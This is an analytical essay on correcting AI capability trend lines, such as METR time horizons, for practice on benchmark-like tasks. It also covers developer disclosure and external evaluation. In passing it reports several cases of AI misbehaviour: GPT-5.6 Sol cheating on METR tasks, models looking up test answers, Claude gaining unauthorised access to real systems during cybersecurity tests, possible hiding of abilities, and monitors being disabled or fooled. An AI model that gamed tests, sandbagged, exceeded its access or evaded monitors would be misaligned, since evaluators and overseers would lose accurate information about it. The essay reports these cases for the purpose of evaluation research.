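To correct a trend line for training on tasks that resemble the test, a forecaster needs to know how much of that training each model had and how much it raised the model's score. A developer's records can show the amount of training, but its effect on the score is harder to determine, and published scores help little.

### Adding exposure to the line

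A trend line for time horizons is a straight line through logarithms. With a term for exposure, it becomes

y = a + b·t + c·e + error

where *y* is the base-2 logarithm of a model's time horizon, so that adding 1 to y doubles the horizon, and *t* is the month of release. Exposure is *e*, on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for the most exposed model on the chart, and *c* is the number of doublings that an exposure of 1 adds. The starting level is *a*, and *b* is the number of doublings per month at constant exposure, which makes 1/b the corrected doubling time.

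Here are four invented models, with c set to 1.

| Release month (t) | Time horizon | y | Exposure (e) | y − c·e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 hours | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 5.7 hours | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 18 | 16 hours | 4 | 1 | 3 |

An ordinary least-squares line through the y column rises by 0.225 a month, which is a doubling time of about 4.4 months. The last column, with the effect of exposure removed, rises by exactly one doubling every six months. Someone who ignored exposure would think horizons were growing 6.5-fold a year, when at constant exposure they grow only fourfold.

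The error in the slope is c times the rate at which exposure grows. In this example, exposure grows by about 0.058 a month. Subtracting that from 0.225 leaves 0.167, or one doubling every six months. If all four models had an exposure of 1, the doubling time would still be six months. This is why giving every model the same extra training, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, can correct a comparison.

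If half of the gain carries over to the kind of work the forecaster cares about, they need to subtract only the other half, which gives a corrected doubling time of 5.1 months.

### Why a similarity score is not enough

Suppose a developer reports that its coding environments have a similarity of 0.8 to some benchmark. That number doesn't measure how much any particular model trained in them. One model might have made 1% of its training attempts in those environments and its successor 40%, and the similarity would still be 0.8.

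Even a full column of exposures would leave c unknown, and the answer depends heavily on it. With the four invented models and their exposures unchanged, the corrected doubling time could be any of these:

| Assumed effect of full exposure (c) | Corrected doubling time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 months |
| 0.5 doublings | 5.1 months |
| 1 doubling | 6.0 months |
| 1.5 doublings | 7.3 months |
| 2 doublings | 9.2 months |

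Estimating c from the scores, by fitting y to both date and exposure, is unreliable here because the newer models are also the more exposed ones. Date and exposure have a correlation of about 0.94 in the invented data, so the fit can barely separate their effects. It gives a c of exactly 1 because the data contain no errors. If the tester had measured the second model's horizon as 2 hours 28 minutes instead of 2 hours, the estimate of c would drop from 1 to 0.2, and the corrected doubling time would drop from 6 months to 4.8.

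A measurement error of 23% is small in this field. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

Adding more models would reduce the error in c only slowly. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on that suite ran from 170 to 729 minutes. With independent errors of that size, the standard error of c would be about 2 doublings for four models and 0.6 for forty models with the same pattern of exposure. These figures may be too high, because the models METR tests attempt the same tasks and so share some of their errors. Even so, public scores are unlikely to be enough to recover c.

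Real capability data have the same problem. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and a heavier emphasis on reinforcement learning. Ability may have started to grow faster, or models may have started to get more practice at what the benchmarks measure, and either would bend the trend line in the same way.

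### Where an estimate of the effect could come from

A developer can estimate the effect by repeating a smaller version of a training run without one family of environments and measuring how far the benchmark score drops. The drop is an estimate of c·e, the whole correction for that model, so nobody has to agree on a scale for exposure first. The transfer ratios described earlier would help the developer choose which families to leave out.

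Outsiders can test the same skills with fresh tasks, in formats that developers are unlikely to have imitated. In the invented example, the four models would have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the fresh tasks, compared with 1, 2, 5.7 and 16 on the original ones. The fresh tasks don't need to be exactly as hard as the originals, because tasks that were harder by the same factor for every model would shorten all the horizons without changing the slope. A forecaster only needs to know whether the gap between the two tests is larger for newer models than for older ones.

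This is expensive, and parts of it may be impossible. METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 models on the January 2026 suite, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours apiece would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a test is fresh in the relevant sense. A list of developers' training environments would help them do so, even if it contained no measurements.

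Comparing existing benchmarks is a rough substitute for disclosure. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, fields that developers have targeted and where a program can check the answer. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, which it tested without external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. A large effect of exposure would produce this pattern. But Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML V2, so it could easily have missed a change, and reinforcement learning may produce more real skill in fields where answers are easy to check.

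A comparison with actual work is also weak evidence in the same direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that the horizon at an 80% success rate on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than in extrapolations of METR's chart. If the only difference were that real work is messier than METR's tasks, by about the same amount throughout, we would expect a large gap but not a growing one. Growing exposure would widen the gap, but so would staff giving the agents harder tasks as they improved. The METR figures in this comparison are also extrapolated from a capability index.

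### What developers would have to disclose

The model suggests seven disclosures, listed here roughly in order of their value to someone correcting a slope.

1. The measured effect of matched practice on each model's score, with its uncertainty. Given this for every model on the chart, a forecaster could manage without most of the other items. The uncertainty matters as much as the estimate: if c in the example were known only to lie between 0.5 and 1.5, the doubling time could be anything from 5.1 to 7.3 months.
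2. The same facts for earlier models. Because constant exposure doesn't affect the slope, a figure for the newest model alone is nearly useless. Suppose a forecaster knew that c was 1 and that the last invented model had an exposure of 1, but knew only that exposure had never fallen from one model to the next. The corrected doubling time could then be anywhere from 4.4 to 6.3 months.
3. The share of training attempts that each model made in the similar environments.
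4. The dates when each environment entered training and when its developer changed it substantially, so that readers can match environments to models.
5. Similarity to each benchmark on which the developer reports a score, worked out separately for each model's mixture of environments. By itself this doesn't correct anything, but it would indicate which scores deserve an experiment or a fresh test.
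6. Whether the developer used the benchmark to choose between *checkpoints*, the versions of a model saved during training. If ten equally good checkpoints each attempted a 500-task benchmark once, the best score would be about 3 points too high by luck alone, assuming independent errors. No inspection of the training data would reveal this.
7. Whether successful attempts in the environments became examples for another model to copy. Otherwise a model could benefit from practice in an environment it had never entered, and a record of reinforcement learning alone would put its exposure at zero.

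The order of this list is a matter of judgement, and the items near the top are mostly the hardest for a developer to provide. A developer could answer the questions about checkpoints and copied attempts with yes or no, and could probably find most of the dates in its records. Measuring the effect takes extra training runs, and an old model's environments may no longer run. A sensible minimum might be to disclose items 3 to 7 for every new model, and to measure the effect on one or two widely used benchmarks for two or three models released well apart.

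### Could a developer game METR's chart?

The example so far is invented, but critics have made a specific complaint of this kind about METR's chart. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, points out that leading models' horizons had risen that year from about one hour to about four, a range in which METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. Most of the longer tasks came from a collection called HCAST, and the HCAST paper describes each task's topic. In the 1-to-4-hour range, most of the tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering.

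A developer could therefore buy or generate many tasks on those topics and train on them. With so few tasks in the range, solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen the measured horizon. The post argues, without accusing anyone of doing this deliberately, that developers have commercial reasons to train for exactly these kinds of work, so the chart measures what they are concentrating on and may not generalise to anything else.

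The post also argued that METR's curve-fitting made an exponential trend almost inevitable. That argument held up badly when a METR employee, commenting in a personal capacity, replaced the curve with a cruder one and still got an exponential trend. The post's author largely accepted this, but still considered the overlap between METR's topics and developers' priorities "the more risky confounder".

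Part of the complaint still applies to METR's later suites. The January 2026 version raised the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. All 73 added tasks came from HCAST, so the concern about public topics remained. The November 2026 suite has much longer tasks, which makes the count of 14 out of date for the newest models. But Kinniment and colleagues aim their evaluations at abilities relevant to AI research and development, work that AI companies badly want their models to do, so models have probably still practised the topics.

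METR (2026) tested part of the complaint in March, in a note on its modelling assumptions. The prompts and solutions of 34 of the 228 tasks are public, with a request not to train on them. When METR recalculated each model's horizon without those tasks, most horizons changed by 5–10%, in either direction. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

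Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five long, public machine-learning research tasks. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one task and from 25–50% to 86–100% on three others. *How to game the METR plot* had predicted that success on these long tasks would change the horizon most, whether the success came from luck, overfitting or skill.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thought the scores were legitimate, since Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems generally, and that the episode mainly showed how much a few tasks can matter. METR's reading is plausible, but practice on similar tasks would probably raise scores on both public and private tasks, so comparing the two can't detect it.

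The private tasks also make disclosure harder, because a developer that wanted to report how closely its environments resemble METR's suite could compare them only with the 34 public tasks and the published descriptions.

### Are better environments already part of the trend?

Ryan Greenblatt takes a different view of the same environments in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Redwood Research, 2025). He was replying to people who thought companies had been training on poor environments and who expected a sudden jump in AI progress once good ones arrived.

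Greenblatt answers that the trend already includes this kind of improvement. Companies acquired better environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, and a substantial part of the progress in that period probably came from them. A straight trend line in AI is the sum of many advances, each of which feels enormous to the people working on it, and the line would bend downwards without a steady supply of them. Companies that put more effort into environments have to take it from other projects that were probably almost as valuable.

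Environments also had plenty of room to keep improving. Greenblatt estimated that if AI companies spent a twentieth of their budgets on them, the total could easily reach $1 billion, enough for a million environments at $1,000 each. Training on one hard software task might use $10 to $1,000 of computing, so spending a similar amount to build the task would be reasonable.

One objection is that companies might have been slow to improve their environments, in which case little of the benefit was in the trend yet. Greenblatt considered this possible but poorly supported. Progress has since run ahead of the old trend. The article's simple extrapolation was that in three years, or about 2028, models would complete half of month-long tasks that are self-contained and easy to check. If models can now complete tasks that take a working week and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported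 of METR's November results, they would reach that point around mid-2027. Better environments may be part of the reason, but so may larger training runs and AI's growing role in AI research. The faster progress therefore counts against the forecast more clearly than against the reasoning behind it.

*How to game the METR plot* and Greenblatt can both be right, because they bear on different forecasts. In terms of the model, Greenblatt expects c·e to go on rising as it has before, so the uncorrected line is a good guide to future scores. The forum post is concerned with how models will do at work they haven't practised, for which c·e should come out. The invented models give these forecasts:

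| What the forecaster wants to predict | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|
| The measured horizon, if exposure keeps rising at the old rate | 38 hours | 247 hours |
| The measured horizon, if exposure stays at 1 | 32 hours | 128 hours |
| The horizon on equally hard but unpractised work | 16 hours | 64 hours |

Whether exposure keeps growing hardly affects the forecast for the next reading on the chart, six months after the last model. A year later, it changes the forecast by a factor of nearly two. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a slowdown, which would move the trend from the first row to the second. Forecasts about work that models haven't practised, such as scientific research or the automation of most office jobs, need the correction no matter how far ahead the forecast date is.

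Real forecasts depend on these distinctions. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used the trend to predict the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run doubling time implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised the central estimate to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster, and put the 80th percentile at about 40. In March, after METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By November the leading models had reportedly reached a working week, or about 40 hours, which was the forecast's 80th percentile.

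Correcting for exposure would have lowered the prediction and made it less accurate. A forecaster who only wants to predict METR's next number shouldn't correct the trend line, because gains from practice count towards that number too. But the case also shows that a short stretch of the line is unreliable. The rise from five hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, implies a doubling time of two months. With METR's private-task figure for Opus 4.6, the doubling time would be nearly five months.

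METR has also used the trend line to judge safety. In its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extended the line to put an upper bound on what OpenAI's models might be able to do over the following six months, and compared that bound with the capabilities a model would need to cause serious harm. The correction over six months is small, and a slope that is somewhat too steep makes the upper bound more cautious. A slope that is too shallow would be worse because it could make the bound too low, which could happen if developers shifted training away from tasks like METR's and towards abilities that matter for the harm in question.

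### Errors that disclosure would leave in place

Even perfect information about exposure would not correct everything that can be wrong with a trend.

- Broken tasks can raise or lower scores whatever a model has practised, as OpenAI's audits of the SWE-bench tests found.
- Agents can look up answers during the test: Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that sealing off the web and the projects' histories cut Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro from 87.1% to 73.0%, but cost the older Opus 4.6 less than a point.
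- Scores have no natural units, and Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available scale makes one extra point always represent the same improvement in ability.
- The choice of tasks affects the slope, and METR's change of suite in January 2026 shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.
- Human times are noisy, and METR's rough estimate is that correcting for this could shorten the leading models' horizons by about 30%.
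- If METR tended to give its harder tasks to stronger professionals, the doubling time itself could be wrong, a possibility that ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.
- The fitted curve can behave oddly at the edges: when METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, a strictly better performance, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

Some of these errors grow over time, as exposure does. For instance, newer models are apparently better at finding answers online, so a forecaster who corrected only for practice could still estimate too steep a slope.

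### What developers measure themselves

AI companies have begun to publish internal measurements that would help with part of this. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's trend in *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. He suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming the data but seeing three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

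The most relevant one here is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. For a forecaster this is partly an advantage, because practice in training environments can't bend the trend in loss. But the trend also leaves out whatever real ability the practice produced. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives some striking figures from a capability index called AECI:

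| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points worse. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

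The score difference between two models with equal loss gives a rough upper limit on how much test-like practice after pretraining could have added to the newer model's score. The limit is probably far above the true amount, since most of the 15.5 points may well come from general reasoning skill. The comparison also works only within one company, because each company measures loss with its own code. A developer can also change a model's loss by changing the mixture of training text or the format of the evaluation.

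Another drawback is that a limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This would probably also increase models' exposure to tasks that resemble public tests, making benchmark trends harder to interpret just as governments and companies began using them to set the pace of development. Kaplan favours combining measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, but none of these would distinguish ability from practice on similar tasks.

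Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes three measures: how much of the company's research AI performs, how well staff can oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The last comes closest to what a forecaster needs. If companies reported how much computing power went into each model's reinforcement learning, outsiders would know whether the total amount of practice was still growing, but not which tests that practice resembled.

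## Can developers tell outside evaluators in private instead?

Developers could tell an outside evaluator in confidence what they won't publish, and OpenAI and Anthropic already answer some of METR's questions about training. The answers help METR interpret its own tests but are much less useful to forecasters, who usually see only METR's conclusions.

### What an evaluator needs to know

Forecasters worry mainly that practice has made a score too high, while evaluators looking for dangerous abilities worry more that a score is too low, because they use low scores to rule out dangers.

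Practice on similar tasks can make a low score more informative. A model that has never used a particular set of tools may fail because they are unfamiliar, and a little training might bring out the ability. If a model still fails after attempting thousands of similar tasks, it probably can't do them. METR seems to have reasoned this way in November 2025, when it judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be only a modest improvement on earlier models. It based this partly on the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, which it expected to be "quite similar to tasks the model will have been directly trained on". METR presented this as its own expectation, not as information from OpenAI.

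An evaluator also needs to know whether a developer has trained on the evaluator's tasks or similar ones. Such training could raise the score, but it could also help a model recognise the test. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could probably tell fairly easily when it was attempting a METR task, so a model inclined to hide its abilities could do so during the test. METR found no evidence that the model had hidden its abilities in the transcripts it checked.

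Long tasks are expensive to build, so an evaluator would also like to know which kinds of work developers have not yet trained models on. A rough list of environment families would be enough for this, and a yes or no might be enough to tell whether an existing test is usable. A forecaster needs amounts and measured effects for a whole series of models, so answers that serve an evaluator well could be nearly useless for correcting a trend line.

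### What METR has asked OpenAI

METR introduced an "assurance checklist" for its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August says OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. METR later said the assertions it had relied on covered expected capabilities, training pressures, the model's affordances (what it had the means to do) and elicitation (getting a model to show its full ability).

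Lucas Sato, a METR employee, wrote in a forum comment that METR had redacted additional details and specific language about the checklist from the public version, along with some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone.

METR published more about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It received an early version of the model on 4 November, sent OpenAI the checklist the next day, and had answers to the most critical portions by 10 November. Its report sets out the assumptions behind the risk assessment and summarises what OpenAI asserted about each. Three of the assertions bear on training:

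- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities.
- It had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its reasoning traces.
- The capabilities that METR measured were consistent with trends based on growth in effective training compute.

OpenAI also said that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed the statements were true and did not verify them.

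These assurances mostly protect against underestimating a model. If OpenAI had trained the model on 100,000 close imitations of METR's tasks, it could still have truthfully said that it had suppressed nothing and had not trained the model to hide its reasoning.

The report discloses only that OpenAI shared confidential information related to another assumption. METR was estimating how far OpenAI's models might advance in six months, and had allowed for OpenAI having similarly capable models in-house 60 days before release. That gave a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. The confidential information made METR more confident in a rounder upper limit of 20 hours, but readers can't judge whether it justified that confidence.

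METR then moved towards assessing whole companies. Its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November describes a plan to assess each developer periodically, partly using information requested from the companies. The resulting Frontier Risk Report covered February and March 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR considered the incentives that the companies' training processes created, and relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

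When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it updated answers to key claims from the pilot questionnaire. METR lists the answers among the materials it received but does not reproduce them in its public summary.

Sol cheated so often that its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, so it was unusually dependent on other evidence. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly from the long-term trend, but practice on similar tasks can affect both.

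METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve what METR published. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential information and intellectual property, and changed no conclusions because of it. OpenAI describes it slightly more broadly, as a "confidentiality and accuracy review". OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat either evaluation as robust formal oversight.

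None of these documents mentions METR asking OpenAI how closely its training environments resembled METR's tasks. METR may still have asked, since it published only a summary of OpenAI's answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and less about the other two models. The closest answer on record is from Anthropic, which told METR that it had not trained Claude Opus 4.6 on the public tasks in METR's suite. That answer does not cover how many similar tasks the model had practised.

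### What "increased confidence" tells a reader

A reader who trusts METR can infer that OpenAI's answers about GPT-5 contained nothing alarming enough to change METR's view, but will find it harder to judge how much weight the answers deserve.

Suppose a reader starts out 80% confident that a result isn't misleading, and that a developer with nothing to hide would always give a reassuring answer. Hearing that answer should raise the reader's confidence to 94% if a developer with a problem would give it a quarter of the time, but only to 84% if such a developer would give it three-quarters of the time. A vague question makes the second case more likely, because a developer can often answer it reassuringly without lying. So the missing wording matters even to a reader who trusts both organisations.

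It is also unclear which error METR had in mind. METR might rightly become more confident that a model wasn't hiding its abilities even if practice on similar tasks had inflated its score. The statement about GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence, at best, that the trend line needs no correction.

### Four ways to share the information

A developer could make a public statement that nobody verifies, answer an evaluator's questions in confidence, let an outside party compute statistics on its data, or let evaluators work inside the company.

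| Arrangement | What the developer could hide | Who could check | Benefit to forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified public statement | Anything the wording leaves out | Almost nobody outside the company | Direct, if the statement is specific and true |
| Confidential answers | Anything the evaluator doesn't think to ask about | The evaluator, mostly through further questions | Small, unless the answers become public |
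| Statistics computed by an outside party | Environments missing from the data | The outside party, for the data it receives | Large, if it publishes figures for each model |
| Evaluators inside the company | Records they can't open or have no time to examine | The evaluators, using internal records | Depends on what the company lets them publish |

A public statement can be accurate and still leave readers with the wrong impression. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading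 indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The private details may have affected METR's verdict. METR had access to them and to extensive other internal data when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer that described its environments as "not substantially similar" to a benchmark could leave out just as much.

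### What confidential answers can change

The clearest case of withheld material changing an evaluator's view comes from October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

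Readers therefore learned that the monitoring was worse than it had looked, though they did not see all the evidence. That was useful, and a similar review could warn them that practice had probably raised a benchmark score a lot. But to correct a trend line, a forecaster needs an estimate of how much practice raised the score.

METR's rules limit what else can reach the public. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Staff may not use non-public information when they comment on AI companies. METR also warns that a forecast on a public prediction market can easily reveal inside knowledge by accident. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that someone at METR who learns what a model has practised can't use that knowledge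 in a public forecast. Colleagues on other projects might not learn it at all.

Developers also have to consider whether an evaluator can keep their information safe. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, other attackers tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, and it increased its spending on security. A developer might reasonably prefer to give an evaluator a statistic rather than a copy of its environments.

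### Computing statistics without releasing the data

In Zhang and colleagues' protocol for leaked test questions, a developer runs a public script and sends out only the scores. The protocol could be adapted to check for similar tasks, with a script that compares prompts, tools and graders as well as text. METR's private tasks would complicate this, because both METR and the developer would have material to keep private. METR would have to show its tasks to the developer, the developer would have to show its environments to METR, or both would have to trust a computer that neither fully controlled.

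The outside party would also have to know that the data were complete. Anthropic had this problem with its own records in 2026, when it searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff identified the missing set only in August, while assembling material to share with METR.

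Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning environments. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

The original omission looks like an honest mistake, and preparing data for an outsider helped reveal it. The scale of the second search also suggests that a large developer has the resources to compare its environments with the main benchmarks. An outside party could ask for the total number of training attempts behind each model and check that the environments it received accounted for all of them. But the developer would also supply that total, so checking it properly would require access to the training logs.

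### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, who would help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. The following month, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR researchers were getting such access to internal systems. If that access extends to training logs, METR could look up how often a model had practised bug fixing instead of asking Anthropic.

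Outside evaluators who work inside a company can find problems that a questionnaire would miss. A METR researcher spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks doing similar work at OpenAI and had found several novel vulnerabilities. If OpenAI didn't know about these, it couldn't have reported them in a questionnaire.

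Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it lacks meaningful independence, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies provide access and free use of their models.

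Evaluators' independence probably matters less when they answer a factual question, such as what share of training attempts involved bug fixing, than when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. Developers' power to revoke access is a bigger problem here, because correcting a trend line requires comparable information about many models over several years.

Even full access would help forecasters only if the evaluators could publish what they found. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, saying it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A detailed account of its training environments might well fit that description. The terms did let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them. METR also added a table of the evidence it could and could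 not discuss, so readers could at least see where the gaps were.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants evaluators to go further and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could judge difficult questions of interpretation for themselves. Cotra also considers most companies' current claims about loss-of-control risk too imprecise for anyone to verify, so auditors alone would not be enough. Companies and evaluators would first have to produce better evidence.

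To correct trend lines without exposing any company's environments, METR could collect exposure data and measured effects from several developers in confidence, then publish the doubling time with and without a correction for practice. The Frontier Risk Report shows that four large developers will give METR non-public information for a joint study. Forecasters would have to trust METR's estimate of the correction, and the corrected trend would lack data from any developer that refused to take part. METR's current proposals to developers concern misalignment incidents, control of internal agents and the acceleration of AI research, and its summaries of them do not mention such a calculation.

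## Why do developers keep their training environments secret?

The largest AI developers do not appear to have explained publicly why they withhold their training environments. Interviews with people in the industry give some of the reasons, and outsiders have to infer the rest. Most of the likely reasons justify withholding the environments themselves, but few justify withholding a handful of summary statistics.

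### What people in the industry report

The best public evidence is the interview study that Barber and Denain published in early 2026. They held calls with nine people and received written answers from nine others. The 18 worked at startups that build environments, at leading AI developers, and at newer companies that train their own models. The study's main price figures are:

- Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A very complex software task can cost $20,000, but that is rare.
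- A copy of a website costs about $20,000, a figure that comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack.
- Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter.
- Exclusive deals, in which the supplier sells to only one customer, cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones.

These numbers are rough. The interviewees are anonymous, and Barber and Denain do not report how many came from each type of company. Founders who sell environments also have a reason to make the market sound valuable. The figure for exclusive deals comes from two founders, who agreed independently.

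Estimates of total spending on environments vary widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending only tens of millions a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, and expects developers' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even $90 million would grow to only $450 million at that rate, though the $1 billion figure may cover more kinds of environment. Wing VC also invests in this market, and helped fund Bespoke Labs, an environment builder that raised $40 million in July 2026, as Dina reported in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (2026).

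The same week, the data supplier Mercor bought the environment builder Deeptune, according to *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026). The most recent spending figure, from November, is a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The estimate covers all kinds of labelling work, and Forbes gave no separate amount for environments.

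### How much a developer could disclose

A developer could release its environments in full, including their files, prompts and graders. It could instead list the supplier of each environment, the software the environment imitates and the date it entered training. Or it could publish only summary statistics for each benchmark on which it reports a score.

A developer could disclose how its training resembles a public test without giving anyone enough detail to rebuild an environment. To take an invented example, it might report that 12% of a model's training attempts were bug fixes graded by hidden tests, as in SWE-bench Pro, compared with 5% for the previous model. It might add that a smaller training run without those tasks scored four points lower.

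The ratings below are judgements about how strong each reason for secrecy is against each amount of disclosure.

| Reason for secrecy | Basis | Full environments | List of sources | Summary statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive value | Reported in the interview study; stated by Anthropic about related evidence | Strong | Moderate | Weak, except for measured effects |
| Supplier contracts | Inferred from reported exclusive deals | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
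| Copied websites and software | Inferred from suppliers' legal disputes | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Hazardous content | Inferred | Strong for some environments | Weak | Very weak |
| Helping rivals or test-takers to train | Inferred | Strong | Weak | Very weak |
| Embarrassment over scores | Inferred | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Poor records | Reported for suppliers; inferred for developers | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |

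### Competitive value

Barber and Denain give three reasons for developers to build environments themselves: to keep their training priorities confidential, to avoid paying suppliers' margins, and to use their own staff's expertise, for instance in AI research. One founder had noticed substantially more of this in-house work recently. Anthropic gave a similar reason for secrecy when it redacted evidence about its research speed from METR's October 2026 assessment, although that evidence was not about training environments.

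Keeping training environments secret probably does have competitive value. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its models improved through post-training and more computing power for reinforcement learning. If so, a rival that knew what those models were trained on would have known a good deal about why they were improving.

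The price of exclusivity gives a rough idea of what developers will pay to keep rivals from training on the same tasks. If a non-exclusive contract cost $400,000 a quarter, making it exclusive would add $1.2 million to $1.6 million. But the buyer could publish the share of its training attempts that used those tasks and still keep rivals from training on them.

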